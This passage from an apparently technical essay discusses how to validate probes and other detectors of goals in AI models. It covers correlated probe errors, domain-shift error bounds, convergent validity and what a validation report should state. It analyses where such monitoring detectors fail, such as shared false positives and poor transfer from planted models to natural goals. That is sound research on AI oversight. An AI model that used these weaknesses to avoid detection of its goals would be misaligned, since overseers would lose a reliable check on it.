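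Lewis and Torgerson think tests can be treated as independent only when they rely on different biology, for example if one examines tissue and the other looks for a pathogen's DNA. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* doesn't treat two similar antibody tests as independent, because both measure the same biological process. A second condition can also cause tests to make the same mistakes. *Latent Class Analysis* suggests that blood in the urine from another cause could produce false positives on more than one test for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Undertraining could similarly cause two goal probes to give the same false positives.

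Probes trained on different models still tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on 15 open models to judge whether claims were true, and compared the mistakes for each pair of models. With one common type of probe, the mistakes were positively correlated for every pair on every dataset, with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the models' own yes-or-no answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the probes' correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell by less than one percentage point. Two probes on a single model would probably share even more mistakes, since their input would also be the same.

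A better pair would be a probe and a counterfactual experiment that tests how the model's behaviour changes when its incentives do. Both can still make the same mistake, as they might when the model is playing a character. But a trace in the activations that has no effect on behaviour could mislead only the probe.

The other two Hui–Walter assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. To get two groups with different proportions of models that have goals, a researcher would probably choose models trained in different ways. But training methods affect how easily a probe can read a property, so the probe may not be equally accurate in both groups.

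Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without labels or an assumption of independence, that two probes share some mistakes. They gave both probes pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both probes accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. For goals, a researcher could use pairs that can't both be true, such as "this agent is trying to reach the square" and "this agent is trying to avoid the square".

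This gives only a minimum, because if both probes accept the false claim and reject the true one, neither contradicts itself and the mistake goes undetected. On three of the datasets, contradictions revealed only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared false acceptances.

### From the test setting to the real one

Even an accurate estimate of a detector's error applies only to the kind of system it was tested on. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how much worse a classifier can do in a new setting. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

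ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the detector, S is the source setting, where it was trained and tested, and T is the target setting, where people will use it. The terms are:

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h), the detector's true error in each setting.
- ½ d(S, T), a measure of how different the two settings look. Take any two classifiers of the same type as the detector and compare how often they disagree with each other in S and in T. This term is the largest difference that any such pair can produce.
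- λ, the lowest total error (error in S plus error in T) that any single classifier of that type can achieve.

The proof compares the detector with the classifier that achieves λ. If the detector is accurate in S, it must mostly agree with that classifier there. If the settings look similar, the two must also mostly agree in T. And if that classifier is accurate in T, the detector must be fairly accurate there too.

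Suppose the source error is 5%, the difference between the settings is 15% and λ is 4%. The detector's error in the target setting is then at most 24%. If λ is 40%, the limit is 60%, which is too high to be useful.

A researcher can estimate the difference term without labels by training a classifier to tell examples from the two settings apart. Estimating λ requires labels in the target setting, because λ includes an error rate there. λ is large when the same evidence means different things in the two settings. In the ten-state MDPs, for example, staying put was a sign of a random policy, but an agent rewarded for being in a particular place should go there and stay. A detector that looks only at how often a policy stays put can't be right in both settings, however similar the policies look.

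Imperfect source labels also make the source error uncertain. It may be as high as m + e, so the full limit is m + e + ½ d(S, T) + λ. With 5% disagreement and 5% wrong labels, the first example's limit rises from 24% to 29%.

In practice, even the terms that a researcher can estimate may make the limit useless. If a classifier of the detector's type can perfectly separate planted models from ordinary ones, the difference term reaches its maximum of 100%. The sampling term is also large for probes. Ben-David and colleagues give it as

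4 × √[(2v × ln(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of unlabelled examples from each setting, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and v measures how flexible the classifiers are. For a linear probe, v is the number of inputs plus one. A probe on GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 inputs, so getting this term below 10% would take about 180 million independent examples from each setting.

The limit describes the worst case, so a detector may transfer much better than the limit guarantees. The limit is most useful for showing what a claim of transfer assumes. A researcher who tests only on planted models and says that the result applies to natural goals is assuming that λ is small, and she should justify that assumption.

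### Agreement between different measures

When there is no reliable standard, researchers can check whether different measures of the same property agree. Psychologists call this convergent validity. They also check for discriminant validity, which means that a measure agrees less with measures of other properties.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Two measures of one trait by different methods should correlate clearly, and more strongly than measures of different traits, even when those share a method. The traits should also be related in the same way whichever method is used.

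One of their examples comes from an earlier study that measured schoolchildren's personalities by peer ratings and by a word-association test. The two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13, while peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The ratings seem to have depended much more on how children rate each other than on the trait being rated.

Campbell and Fiske describe agreement between very similar methods as reliability, and reserve validity for agreement between very different ones. Comparing two probes on the same activations is therefore a poor test of validity. Their agreement would show that the result is repeatable, but not that either probe detects goals.

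AI benchmarks have the same problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

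Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Either bias or bad reasoning could lead a model to answer "John".

A similar check on a goal detector would compare it with a behavioural measure of goals, and also with measures of capability and amount of training. Suppose the detector and the behavioural measure each have a correlation of 0.8 with the amount of training. Even if they had nothing else in common, they would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. A researcher who reported only the 0.64 could easily mistake it for good evidence of validity. She should check whether the two measures still agree among systems with the same amount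 of training.

Neither kind of evidence is decisive. Weak agreement may mean that a measure is bad, or that the measures use different definitions. For example, MEG and the capability-relative score should disagree about an agent that tries hard and fails. Desai and colleagues note that safety concepts may have several dimensions, so weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are badly made. A strong correlation with capability is ambiguous too, because more capable systems may really be more goal-directed. The evidence is strongest when measures with different likely confounds agree, and still agree among systems of equal capability and training.

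### What a validation report should state

A reader needs enough information to work out the range of possible error for herself. The report should therefore state:

- The definition of the property, what each label records, and the systems to which the result is meant to apply.
- How often the detector disagreed with the labels, separately for positive and negative examples, with confidence intervals based on the number of separately trained systems.
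- The likely share of wrong labels, how the researcher estimated it, and the resulting range for the true error. If she has no estimate, she should give the range for several plausible values.
- Any mistakes that the detector and the labels might share, and whether the detector learned from labels of the same kind.
- How common the property is in the test set and how common it is likely to be in use, with the probability that a positive or negative result would be correct there.
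- For any corrected rate, the uncorrected rate and the number of known positives and negatives behind the correction.
- How easily a classifier can tell the test systems from those in the intended setting, and why the same evidence should mean the same thing in both.
- How strongly the detector's scores correlate with other measures of the property, and with capability, amount of training and any other suspected confound.

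Suppose a detector disagrees with the labels on 5 of 60 separately trained models. The measured disagreement is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 18%. If up to 15% of the labels could be wrong, the detector's true error on systems like these could be from 0 to 33%. The report should give that range next to the apparent accuracy of 92%.
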